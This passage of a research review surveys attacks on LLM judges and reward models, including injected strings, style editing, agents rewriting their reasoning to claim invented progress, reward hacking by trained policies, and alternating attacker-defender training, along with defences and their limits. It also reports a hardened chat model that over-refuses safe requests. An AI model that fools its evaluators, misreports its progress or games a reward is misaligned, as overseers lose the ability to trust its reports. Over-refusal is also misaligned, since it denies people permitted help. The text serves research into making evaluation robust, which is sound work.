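| Multi-sub RM | As found | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | −1.2 |
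| Multi-sub RM | Nine kinds equally | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% | −2.3 |

With the first recipe, Omni-Judge overfitted almost completely. The success rate of known attacks fell from 99.1% to zero, while that of held-out attacks rose slightly. On one problem set, 99% of the held-out successes came from a single kind of string, which imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. The search had found no such strings on Llama models, so Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama, had not trained on any.

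More training strings did not necessarily help. Training Omni-Judge on ten strings spread across the nine kinds cut held-out success from 30% to 4.0%. Training on the ten strings that had fooled it on the most problems raised held-out success to 98.2%, and a set of fifty, 41 of them from just two kinds, raised it to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain, but noise is unlikely to explain a rise from 30% to nearly 100%. Hardening on a narrow set of attacks can apparently make a judge more vulnerable to other attacks. Training on only five strings cut held-out success to 1.3%, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers.

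Li, Wu and Liu also repeated their search on the hardened judges, one of the few adaptive tests of hardening. Before hardening, the search had found a working string for every problem against Qwen3-30B; afterward, none of the 807 candidates it produced worked. The search also found nothing against the hardened Omni-Judge, but this is weaker evidence, because even before hardening, a search aimed directly at Omni-Judge had found only 35 real exploits, each of which worked on a single problem.

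A new search on two other models produced 3,954 more strings. These fooled Omni-Judge on 12.3% of problems after hardening with the nine-kind recipe and on about 31% after hardening with the other recipe. The broader recipe therefore held up against new strings from the same search method, but a different method might fool the judge more often. Nobody in this study hardened the judges a second time.

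### Changing the prompt

Operators who use a judge through a commercial service usually can't retrain it, but they can rewrite its prompt or add checks around it. Li, Xu and colleagues cover these options in RobustJudge, a test suite with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Eight of the attacks make fixed changes to an answer, and the other seven use some kind of search. Each test starts with a good reference answer and a deliberately poor answer that a person has checked.

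The strongest attack combined several simpler injected instructions. In head-to-head comparisons on translation, it made judges fail to choose the reference answer 51.1% of the time. Random guessing would also fail half the time, so the attack made the comparisons nearly uninformative but did not guarantee a win for the attacker.

The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. The table shows the success rates against two small judges of one attack, in which the attacker pretends that the judging task is already finished.

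| Judge prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Google Vertex | 49.2% | 73.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 0.0% |

The Arena-Hard prompt is the worst choice for Mistral and the best for Llama, so operators can't simply copy a prompt that worked for someone else.

Li, Xu and colleagues looked for a better prompt by changing one component of the Arena-Hard prompt at a time. At each step they kept the wording that best resisted one attack, using one judge, OpenChat-3.5, and one language pair. On Mistral, the new prompt cut that attack's success rate from 96.3% to 14.2%. The combined attack, which they had not used for tuning, fell from 87.1% to 38.3%. Both attacks became much weaker, but the combined attack now succeeded 24 points more often than the one used for tuning. On OpenChat, the judge they had tuned the prompt for, the attack used for tuning became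 more successful, rising from 3.3% to 14.2% across language pairs, although they report that the new prompt consistently beats the existing ones.

Marking off the answer with delimiters, repeating the instructions after it, or telling the judge to ignore injected commands did not help. Attack success rose by one to four points in each case.

### Filters and panels of judges

In RobustJudge, filters that reject improbable text lowered attack success by 32 to 38 points, but they also rejected more than half of the honest answers. A separate language model asked to spot attacks lowered success by 32 points and rejected only a third of the honest answers. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their attackers knew which defence was in place, so the defences would probably lower success by less against an attacker who did.

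How well a filter works also depends on the judge. When Li, Wu and Liu removed every string containing special markers or words associated with a verdict, the attacks' held-out success rate against the unhardened Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Against Qwen3-30B, it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because this judge also accepted ordinary text. A single everyday word of agreement, submitted as the whole answer, fooled it on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the problem set. A filter that blocked this word would also block many honest answers.

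A judge that resists a fixed set of known attacks can still be vulnerable to a new one. Li, Xu and colleagues tried six standard attacks on a flawed answer scored by PAI-Judge, a commercial service run by Alibaba Cloud, and the scores barely changed. A search guided by the returned scores didn't reliably raise them either. But when the researchers added long, irrelevant text to the answer that the search had produced, the average of the service's five detailed scores rose from about 3 to about 8 out of 10, although the flaws were still there. The effect was erratic, and in a more advanced version of the service some lengths of text lowered the overall score to about 1. All of these tests used a single answer, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

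*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) compared three fixed attacks with an evolutionary search. The search starts with 50 versions of an attack, keeps those that work best, mixes and rewords them, and repeats this for 20 generations, using 1,000 queries in all. An attack counts as successful if it shifts the judge's score by at least two points or changes the winner.

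| Judge | Best fixed attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the search was at best slightly better than a well-chosen fixed attack. Perhaps undefended judges are so easy to fool that adapting an attack to them adds little. The models are also old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

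The search's success against Gemma-3-4B fell from 73.8% to 58.4% with a filter for improbable text, and to 42.1% with that filter and two others together. Panels of different judges, which decide by majority vote, did best:

| Judges on the panel | Success of the evolutionary search |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% |
| 7 | 19.3% |

Gemma-3-4B was the weakest judge in the study, so using it as the baseline makes other results look better. Claude 3 Opus alone did almost as well as the panel of three.

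Maloyan suggests that the result arises because an attack tailored to one model works only partly on the others, so the rest can outvote the model it fools. The usual mathematical argument for juries, that a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, doesn't explain the result, because it requires each member to be right more than half the time and their errors to be independent. Under this attack, most of the open models were wrong more than half the time. If Maloyan is right, the panel is protected mainly because the attacker targeted one of its members. An attacker who could optimise against the panel's joint verdict would look for text that fools a majority. Attacks moved between the open models with a success rate of 51% to 63%, which would give that attacker a good starting point.

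Yang and colleagues tried to protect judges from their style-editing program by estimating how much features such as length and headings contribute to a score, then subtracting that amount, much as AlpacaEval corrects for length. The correction barely changed the scores, and a more flexible version did no better. The program seems to have exploited judges' preferences that the correction didn't measure.

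In a test on research papers, the program raised the average score given by the judge DeepSeek-R1 from 5.67 to 7.63, but most of that gain didn't depend on learning the judge's preferences. Repeatedly rewriting the papers for fluency and clarity, with no special style changes, raised the average to 6.84, and randomly chosen style changes raised it to 7.31. Learning which changes the judge rewarded added only about 0.3 of the two points, so an operator who kept attackers from learning this would still see most of the increase. Some of that remaining increase may be a real improvement in the writing.

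### Judges that believe an agent's account of its work

Judges increasingly grade agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. The judge sees what the agent did, screenshots of the results, and the reasoning the agent wrote at each step. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether changing the reasoning alone can change the verdict. The experimenters had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 800 records of agents working on websites, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine judges then decided whether the agents had completed their tasks.

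Rewriting the reasoning to invent progress worked best. It raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27.3 points, a relative increase of 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to 56%. Changing the tone without adding false claims typically raised false positives by 5 to 10 points. Relative increases can mislead when the starting rate is low. When the rewritten reasoning blamed made-up website problems, o4-mini's false positives rose by 117% from a low base, an increase of only 7.5 points.

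The judges often accepted a statement that their own evidence contradicted. In one case, the agent clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include the claim that it had selected the right date.

The experimenters also ran two live agents on 50 tasks. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The agents completed nearly the same share of tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

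Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped to varying degrees. When that reasoning described invented progress, GPT-4o's false positives rose by 27 points without the warning and 18 with it. The rise fell from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, a weaker judge. This was an easy test because the warning described the same trick that the judges then faced.

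Extra computation also helped somewhat. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 cut the rise in false positives from about 36% to 22%. For GPT-4o, a majority vote over 32 judgments instead of 4 cut the rise from about 93% to 84%, apparently measured as a relative increase. Repeated votes by one judge correct random errors but not a mistake the judge makes nearly every time.

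The strongest warnings, or hiding the agent's reasoning altogether, made judges up to 30% to 40% less likely to change a correct verdict of failure, but they also lowered recall, the share of real successes that the judge recognises, by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these defences mostly make judges stricter and don't help them tell real progress from invented progress.

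### When the judge that keeps score is wrong

Researchers also use judges to count how often attacks on other models succeed, so a judge's mistakes can make the count wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures this error for jailbreaks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, ran five attacks on four open models, and used one judge to pick out replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%.

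That share is the judge's precision, meaning the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. The researchers use precision to correct the reported success rate:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose attack A has a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 30%, while attack B has 50% and 80%. After correction for precision, A succeeds 27% of the time and B 40%, so B is the stronger attack. Similarly, with Gemma-3-1B, an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the most harmful-looking one appeared to be the best of those compared, but had the lowest success rate after correction.

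Collecting several flagged replies per request makes a false alarm less likely. If each has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* flagged replies is harmful is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.22, the formula gives 22% for one reply, 71% for five and 92% for ten. The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request may misread similar replies in the same way. Ten flagged replies would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

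The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Many results were close to that. For direct requests with no attack, one judge was right 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from Gemma-27B.

This result doesn't show that judges perform near chance in general, because people labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged. That sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also leaves out any harmful replies the first judge missed, so the study can't be used to estimate how many there were. Missed replies matter when measuring defences, because a defence could seem to work merely by making harmful replies harder for the judge to recognise.

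A panel of judges didn't solve the problem here. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17% on replies that all the others got wrong. Maloyan's panels did much better, probably because an attack tuned to one judge causes errors that the others don't share. Ambiguous or strangely written replies seem to confuse many judges in the same way.

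Similar doubts apply to some tests of judges. Yang and colleagues had to show that their edits preserved an answer's meaning, and relied partly on a language model to check this. Zhao and colleagues could easily tell when the judge was wrong, as could Li, Wu and Liu when they replaced whole answers, because a punctuation mark can't be a correct solution to a maths problem. Their false-positive rates are among the most reliable figures in this area.

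RobustJudge's scores for single answers are harder to interpret. Li, Xu and colleagues subtract the change in an answer's measured quality from the change in its score, so an attack also counts as a success if the inserted text lowers the quality and the judge leaves the score unchanged. This may partly explain why the combined attack succeeded in 94.6% of these tests but only 51.1% of comparisons. The success rate also does not measure how much scores rose. Attacks against GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the average rise, after subtracting the change in quality, was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

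*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which compares judges over 64,478 calls, uses two checks that would make such figures easier to trust. The experimenters count an attack as breaking a decision only if the judge got the unattacked version right. They also send each judge the same unattacked input twice to see how often its answer changes, and disregard any attack effect smaller than that. Without the second check, a search that tries 25 versions and keeps the highest score will seem to make progress even against a judge whose scores vary only at random.

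## Experiments that train attacker and defender in turn

Li, Wu and Liu hardened each judge once and then searched for new attacks. Alternating training repeats those two steps for several rounds, usually with a language model as the attacker:

1. The experimenters train the attacker against the current defender, rewarding it for outputs that fool the defender.
2. They collect the attacks that worked.
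3. They retrain the defender to respond correctly to those attacks, often with ordinary inputs mixed in so that it doesn't become too strict.
4. They return to step 1 with the new defender.

The attacker usually learns in the same way as the policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Its success at the end of step 1 in round *j* estimates *S*(*j*, *j*), the success of fresh attacks on the current defender. But if an experiment ends with step 3, no attacker has trained against the final defender.

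### An AI paper reviewer

In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) hardened the judge DeepReviewer-14B, an open model that reviews research papers and rates them from 1 to 10. Their attacker is a smaller language model that reads a paper and writes 8 to 12 sentences meant to steer the reviewer. The experimenters then insert these sentences into the paper. The attacker's reward is the increase in the paper's rating, averaged over four simulated reviewers.

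Retraining uses the attacked paper and two reviews the reviewer has already written, one of the clean paper and one of the attacked version. It makes the reviewer more likely to produce the first review when given the attacked paper, and less likely to produce the second. This teaches the reviewer to ignore the inserted text but not necessarily to review better, because its review of the clean paper may also have been wrong.

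Xin and colleagues ran three rounds on 500 papers from one conference and tested the result on 1,286 papers from another. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the reviewer once, on the first round's attacks. The table shows how many of the conference's rejected papers the AI reviewer would have accepted.

| Attacker | No hardening | Trained once | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | not given | 29.5% |
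| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

Three rounds of training worked better than one against every attacker, but only by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. The test included roughly 800 rejected papers, so each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, and chance could account for much of the difference. Against the two Qwen attackers, most of the benefit came from the first round.

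The hardened reviewer also became stricter. Judging by its error rates, it accepted about 57% of all papers under the Qwen3-4B attack before hardening and 48% afterwards. It wrongly rejected 33.7% of good papers, up from 25.9%. The copy trained once wrongly rejected 37.5%, so the extra rounds reduced both kinds of error against this attacker.

The attack still raised the hardened reviewer's ratings by 0.09 to 0.24 points, depending on the quality of the paper, and changed 17% to 30% of its decisions. Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, since the reviewer's rating of the same paper varies by about half a point from run to run. Xin and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the final reviewer, and such an attacker might have had larger effects.

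The attacker also worked against judges it had never trained on. It raised the share of rejected papers that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 24.5% to 86.2%, and the share that GPT-5.4 accepted from 32.7% to 51.6%. An operator who uses alternating training to harden one judge therefore also creates an attacker that may work better on other people's judges.

### Finding answers that two reward models disagree about

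An attacker that only tries to raise a judge's score may do so by writing better answers. To prevent this, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as a check. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find answers that the target reward model likes and the other one dislikes. If *R*₁ is the target's score, *R*₂ the other model's score and *T* the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same question, the policy earns

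*R*₁ − *λR*₂, if *R*₁ > *T*

and always earns less if *R*₁ is below *T*. The experimenters tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for *λ*. Suppose that *λ* is 10 and *T* is 0. An answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other model earns 21, while an answer that scores 2 and 1 earns −8. The policy therefore learns to look for bad answers that still score above average with the target.

The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human annotators agreed that the target model had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled attacks. Simply training a policy on the target's score for three times the usual number of steps gave figures of only 18% to 24%. Each reward model had a different weakness: one overrated answers that repeated the question, another failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third gave high scores to text without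 punctuation.

To harden the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer with an ordinary answer of above-average score and labelled the ordinary one as better. This required no human labels. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and trained the attacker again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so they stopped. The hardened model's accuracy on a standard set of ordinary comparisons was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for a conventionally trained one.

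Bukharin and colleagues retrained the attacker against each new reward model, so their result is better evidence of convergence than SafeReview's. However, the attacker can only find answers that the two models score differently. Training the target on answers that the second model scores low probably makes the two models more alike, and once their scores match, the attacker finds nothing even if both models are wrong. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses answers that both models overrate.

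They also trained ordinary policies on the hardened model's scores, a test that doesn't depend on the second model. Those policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the pairs were too similar to one another, much like the narrow training sets that made Omni-Judge more vulnerable.

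### A judge that changes with the model it grades

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains one of its models on the scores of a judge, a reward model, for ten rounds, though without intending to fool it. In each round, a "Challenger" learns to write tasks that a "Solver" answers badly, and the Solver learns to write answers that the judge scores highly. The experimenters then retrain the judge.

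Retraining the judge on its own verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer the tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

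They checked these labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. When the label favoured the Solver's answer, Claude agreed in 88% of the first round's pairs and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. When the label favoured the assembled answer, Claude agreed in only 21% of the first round's pairs, in fewer than half until the fourth round, and in roughly 70% to 80% later. If Claude was right, most of these labels were wrong in each of the first three rounds.

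Even so, the average score of a small Qwen model rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks, and was still rising in round ten. In a control run with a frozen judge, the Solver did almost as well for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Two earlier self-training methods peaked in the second round.

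Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. A Solver that had begun to exploit the judge's errors might produce a similar plateau, and the average scores can't separate these explanations. Much of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, whose judge is also exploitable. The results do suggest that training a judge and a policy together can remain stable for ten rounds. Chu and colleagues measured the Solver's performance but did not test how well the final judge resisted attack.

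### Hardening a chat model

Most of these experiments harden a model that answers requests or carries out tasks, rather than a judge. Such a model can often stop an attack by refusing, but a judge must still score the answer correctly. The results may therefore overstate how easy it is to harden a judge. The evidence about attackers probably applies better to judges, since the attacker learns from a score in both cases.

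Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, hardened the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against people who reword harmful requests. Their attacker gets no examples of existing jailbreaks. Its reward is

*R* = *S* × *I*

where *S* is 0 if the model refuses, and otherwise measures how specific and convincing the harmful reply is. *I* measures how fully the reply meets the original request. Multiplying the two prevents an easy trick, in which the attacker turns a dangerous request into a harmless one and gets credit for a reply. If *S* is 0.9 and *I* is 0.1, the product is only 0.09, whereas their average would be 0.5.

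The experimenters then trained the chat model on the attacks that had worked, first by rewarding refusals and then by having it imitate its own best refusals alongside helpful answers to ordinary questions. They tested it with five outside attack methods kept out of training. One of these, PAIR, adapts to the defence by rewriting its request in response to the model's refusals.

Harm scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The PAIR column averages two sets of requests. The last two columns show results for CHASE's own attacker, apparently measured against the model it had just trained on.

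| Rounds of hardening | Harm score, five outside methods | Harm score, PAIR | Own attacker, success rate | Own attacker, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.479 | 0.667 | 51% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.508 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.346 | 76% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.248 | not tested | not tested |

By the third round, the five methods together did about a quarter as much harm as before. The hardened model still refused fewer than half of PAIR's attempts, so PAIR did better than the average suggests.

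CHASE's own attacker got past the model more often each time, but the replies it obtained became vaguer and less convincing. Counting only successes would therefore make the attacker appear to be winning. The attacker's harm score hardly changed between the last two measurements, so the harm from new attacks may have been leveling off at a low but nonzero level.

Markasserithodi and colleagues also ran one round of the same hardening process on attacks from PAIR instead of from their own attacker. This reduced harm from PAIR by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other, but harm across all five methods fell by only 29%, compared with 43% for one round of CHASE. As with Omni-Judge, the variety of the training attacks mattered a lot.

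After one round, the model refused about 56% of 250 safe requests chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, including most questions about games and fiction. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that it refused none of 100 everyday requests, but those requests came from the same collection as the helpful examples used in training. If later rounds made the model refuse more readily, part of the fall in its harm score reflects a less useful model.

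### Hardening an agent, with one side frozen

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) hardened a software-using agent against instructions hidden in the material it reads. The experiment ran for ten rounds and, unlike the others, also tested freezing each side in turn. The attacker is a search program that uses a language model to write the attacks. The program favours approaches that have often worked and that take effect only after the agent has carried on normally for several steps. Like the style-editing program described earlier, it also tries some approaches it has barely used.

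Training rewards the agent separately for refusing hidden instructions and for making progress on the user's task, so abandoning the task doesn't count as a good defence. This seems to have worked, since the final agent completed 77.9% of ordinary tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, up from 63.2% before hardening.

| Run | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides change | 29.4% | 3.2% |
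| Attacker frozen | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Agent frozen | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When the attacker was frozen, the attack success rate fell to 4.5% within three rounds. An agent can easily learn to resist a fixed set of attacks, so this low rate is weak evidence of how well it would resist new ones. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the agent trained with the evolving attacker, compared with 9.7% for the one trained on fixed attacks.

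Yang, Ou and colleagues also attacked the final agent with two outside programs that adapt to the defence under test. These succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the experiment's own attacker in its last round. The comparison is rough because the tests contain different tasks, but it suggests that 3.2% was too low an estimate of the agent's vulnerability. The hardening did generalise well, since the outside programs succeeded 18.9% and 17.5% of the time against the best competing defence tested.

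### Whether a falling curve shows convergence

Markasserithodi and colleagues describe their shrinking improvements as a sign that the contest is converging. The average harm score fell by 0.207 in the first round, 0.110 in the second and 0.047 in the third. If each later fall were 43% of the one before, as the third was, the score would level off at about 0.08. If each round instead cut the remaining score by 29%, as the third did, it would approach zero. Three rounds are too few to show whether the defence would reach a stalemate or become robust.

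A low success rate may also mean only that the attacker ran out of time. When Yang, Ou and colleagues froze the original agent, attack success more than doubled as the search continued, so the first round's 27.3% was far below what the same attacker could eventually achieve. The 3.2% success rate against the final agent might also rise if the attacker had ten rounds against that agent alone. The outside programs offer a partial check, but freezing the final agent and continuing the search would be the most direct test.

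The amount of training each side gets per round can determine whether the attacker's success rate rises or falls over time. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker against a chat model for 12 rounds. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The attacker got up to 128 training steps per round and the chat model about 12, according to the settings in Tava's second study of the same setup. The attacker's typical success rate against the current chat model rose from about 4% in its first three updates to 40% in its last three.

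In the second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), 57% to 65% of attacks on the chat model being trained succeeded near the end, compared with 51% to 67% against a frozen copy of the original. The defensive training had therefore made little difference. Yet from the eighth round on, training had moved the chat model toward refusal on every known attack in the final stretch of each update. That looks like displacement, although a model can move toward refusal without refusing. With ten times as much training for the chat model, the same two models might produce a falling attack success rate.

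Some work on alternating training starts from an equilibrium rather than a curve. MAGIC models the contest as a game in which the attacker rewrites a request and the defender then replies. At equilibrium, the defender replies as well as it can to every possible rewrite, including those the attacker would never choose. *DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026), which builds on MAGIC's game, describes that equilibrium as idealised. It argues that in practice training tends to get stuck at a "shallow equilibrium", where the attacker repeats a few methods and the defender handles only those. Neither side changes much at that point, so the contest appears to have settled, but an attacker with different methods could still succeed. Such training doesn't satisfy the conditions for equilibrium discussed earlier.

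### Attackers that repeat themselves

Tava's two studies, both from November 2026, measured how quickly an attacker loses its variety. The first follows three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. If *d*(*u*) is the average distance between attacks on the same request after update *u*, the share of the original variety that remains is

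retention = *d*(*u*)/*d*(0)

The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. At first, the attackers often succeeded by asking for the harmful content in another format. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

Part of the change came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tended to be closer together even before training. With length roughly matched, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also stopped once he saw that the results had reached the level he had set as evidence of narrowing, so his margins of error are too small. But other researchers had already reported the same kind of narrowing in alternating training, and all three of his runs ended at nearly the same level.

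In Tava's second study, one run trained both sides, one froze the defender and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

| Run | Retention after 12 attacker updates | Retention after 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides train | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so a changing defender can't be the main cause. A changing defender did seem to delay the narrowing, perhaps because an attack that stops working no longer earns a reward. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the first two runs had already diverged noticeably after two updates, before their settings differed.

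Tava thinks the most likely cause is a reward that depends only on success. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one request and 4 succeed. The training method subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each attack's score and divides by the standard deviation, so each success counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. A successful attack of a new kind gets the same +1.7 as the third near-copy of an old one. If one kind works slightly more often, it gets more of the reward, so the attacker writes more of it and its share grows again in the next round.

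The records are consistent with this. From the first update onward, successful attacks were less varied than attacks overall, and attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. By the end of the run in which both sides trained, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Tava ruled out some other explanations, such as the way the program selected attacks for training. But he didn't change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, so the cause isn't proven.

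A narrow attacker can still be strong. By the twelfth round of Tava's first study, the first attack on each request succeeded against the original chat model 58% to 85% of the time, up from almost never. In alternating training, however, a well-trained defender might learn to stop the attacker's few remaining methods when the attacker no longer produces anything else that training could reinforce. The attacker's success rate would then fall even though other methods would still work. Tava's defenders were too lightly trained to show this. It could also happen to attackers trained against judges, since SafeReview's attacker learns by a similar method and its reward doesn't include variety either.

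Yu and colleagues designed DACE to prevent both this narrowing and what they call forgetting, in which old attacks start to work again, as in the cycles described earlier.

To encourage variety, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, or 120 cells. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in cells it has rarely used, with the full bonus for a success in the emptiest cell. A failed attack earns half the bonus that a success would, so the attacker still has some reason to explore. Rewarding only new wording wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could rephrase the same idea.

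The attacker labels the style of each of its attacks, and DACE uses that label to choose the cell, so training can reward the attacker for mislabelling old attacks as new ones. Yu and colleagues try to limit this by first training the attacker on correctly labelled examples and checking labels afterwards.

Against forgetting, DACE keeps a pool of attacks that have worked and mixes some of them into later training. If an attack has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, its estimated chance of success is

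(1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*)

One success gives an estimate of 2/3. A refusal lowers this to 1/2, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.4, which is low enough for DACE to drop the attack from the pool. DACE also gives old results less weight each round, because the defender may have changed since.

Yu and colleagues report that the defender resists unfamiliar attacks better and keeps its general abilities, and that the attacker uses more kinds of attack than in earlier systems. Dropping attacks that no longer work saves training time, but an operator still needs them to test for cycles.

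### The evaluator is also a target

In most of these experiments, a language model judges whether an attack on another model has succeeded. Rewarding the attacker when this judge declares success also rewards it for fooling the judge. In EvoSafety, another system of this kind, the attacker did fool the judge.

The evaluator's mistakes during training affect what the attacker and defender learn, as well as the count of successful attacks. If the evaluator mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, the defender learns to refuse harmless requests. If it misses some kinds of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting them and stops trying, so the measured results improve even though the defender remains vulnerable to those attacks.

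Bukharin and colleagues checked their evaluators against humans and found large errors. For Adv-RM's attacks on one reward model, humans judged that 83% had worked, but one LLM judge counted 71% and another 24%. For a synonym-swapping attack on a different reward model, humans counted about 20%, while the same two judges counted 56% and 2%. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared their evaluator with people on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.84. Those examples weren't selected for having fooled the evaluator, but training does select for examples that fool it, which could make its errors much more common.

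Attacks on judges can be easier to score. In SafeReview, the inserted sentences add nothing to the research, so if they raise a paper's rating by more than random variation would, the reviewer has made an error. But for a rewritten abstract or a long answer with a subtle mistake, the experimenters would need human experts or some other independent check.

### What a convincing test would need

To show that a judge has become robust, experimenters could freeze its final version and train new attackers against it. Some should start from an untrained model, because the attacker from the last round may have lost most of its variety. Others should use different base models and search methods, including at least one not used to harden the judge. SafeReview could have done this with its existing setup by running the attacker's training once more.

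The new attackers should get more computing power than the attacker had in any earlier round, and the experimenters should report the attack success rate at several compute budgets. A rate that stays at 3% while the budget grows a hundredfold is much better evidence of robustness than a 3% rate measured at one budget. If the rate rises from 3% to 30%, the hardening has mainly increased the computing power that a successful attack needs.

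The final success rate should be measured by evaluators the attackers never trained against, preferably people who don't know which answers are attacks. They should also label some of the attempts that the automatic evaluator counted as failures. The same report should include the judge's accuracy on honest answers and the success rates of all the old attacks.

Several complete runs would be necessary, because Tava's runs varied a good deal before they converged on similar levels of diversity. None of the judge studies described here meets all these conditions. CoDeL comes closest, with ten rounds, frozen controls and outside adaptive attacks, but it hardened an agent rather than a judge and didn't let an attacker keep training against the final version.

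## What happens when a model is trained against its own judge

Few of the alternating experiments keep training an attacker against one fixed defender. An ordinary reinforcement learning run trains its policy against a fixed judge by default, often for hundreds of steps. The policy can learn to exploit the judge's flaws without any intent to deceive, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever the judge rewards.

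The problem is older than LLM judges. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that went after points instead of trying to finish the race. The reward its designers wrote only roughly matched what they wanted, and a judge's score has the same flaw.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy usually ends up exploiting only one or two of them. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which one would come first from two measurements taken before training. They call the product of the two a pattern's exposure:

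exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

Here *N* is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step from that pattern when training begins.

One of the runs involved two kinds of worthless answer. The first contains a claim that it is correct because of the advanced methods behind it. The second contains a claim that theorems prove it correct, but no working.

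| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of advanced methods | 2.16% | 61% | 3.4 |
| Claim of proof without working | 0.39% | 90% | 0.9 |

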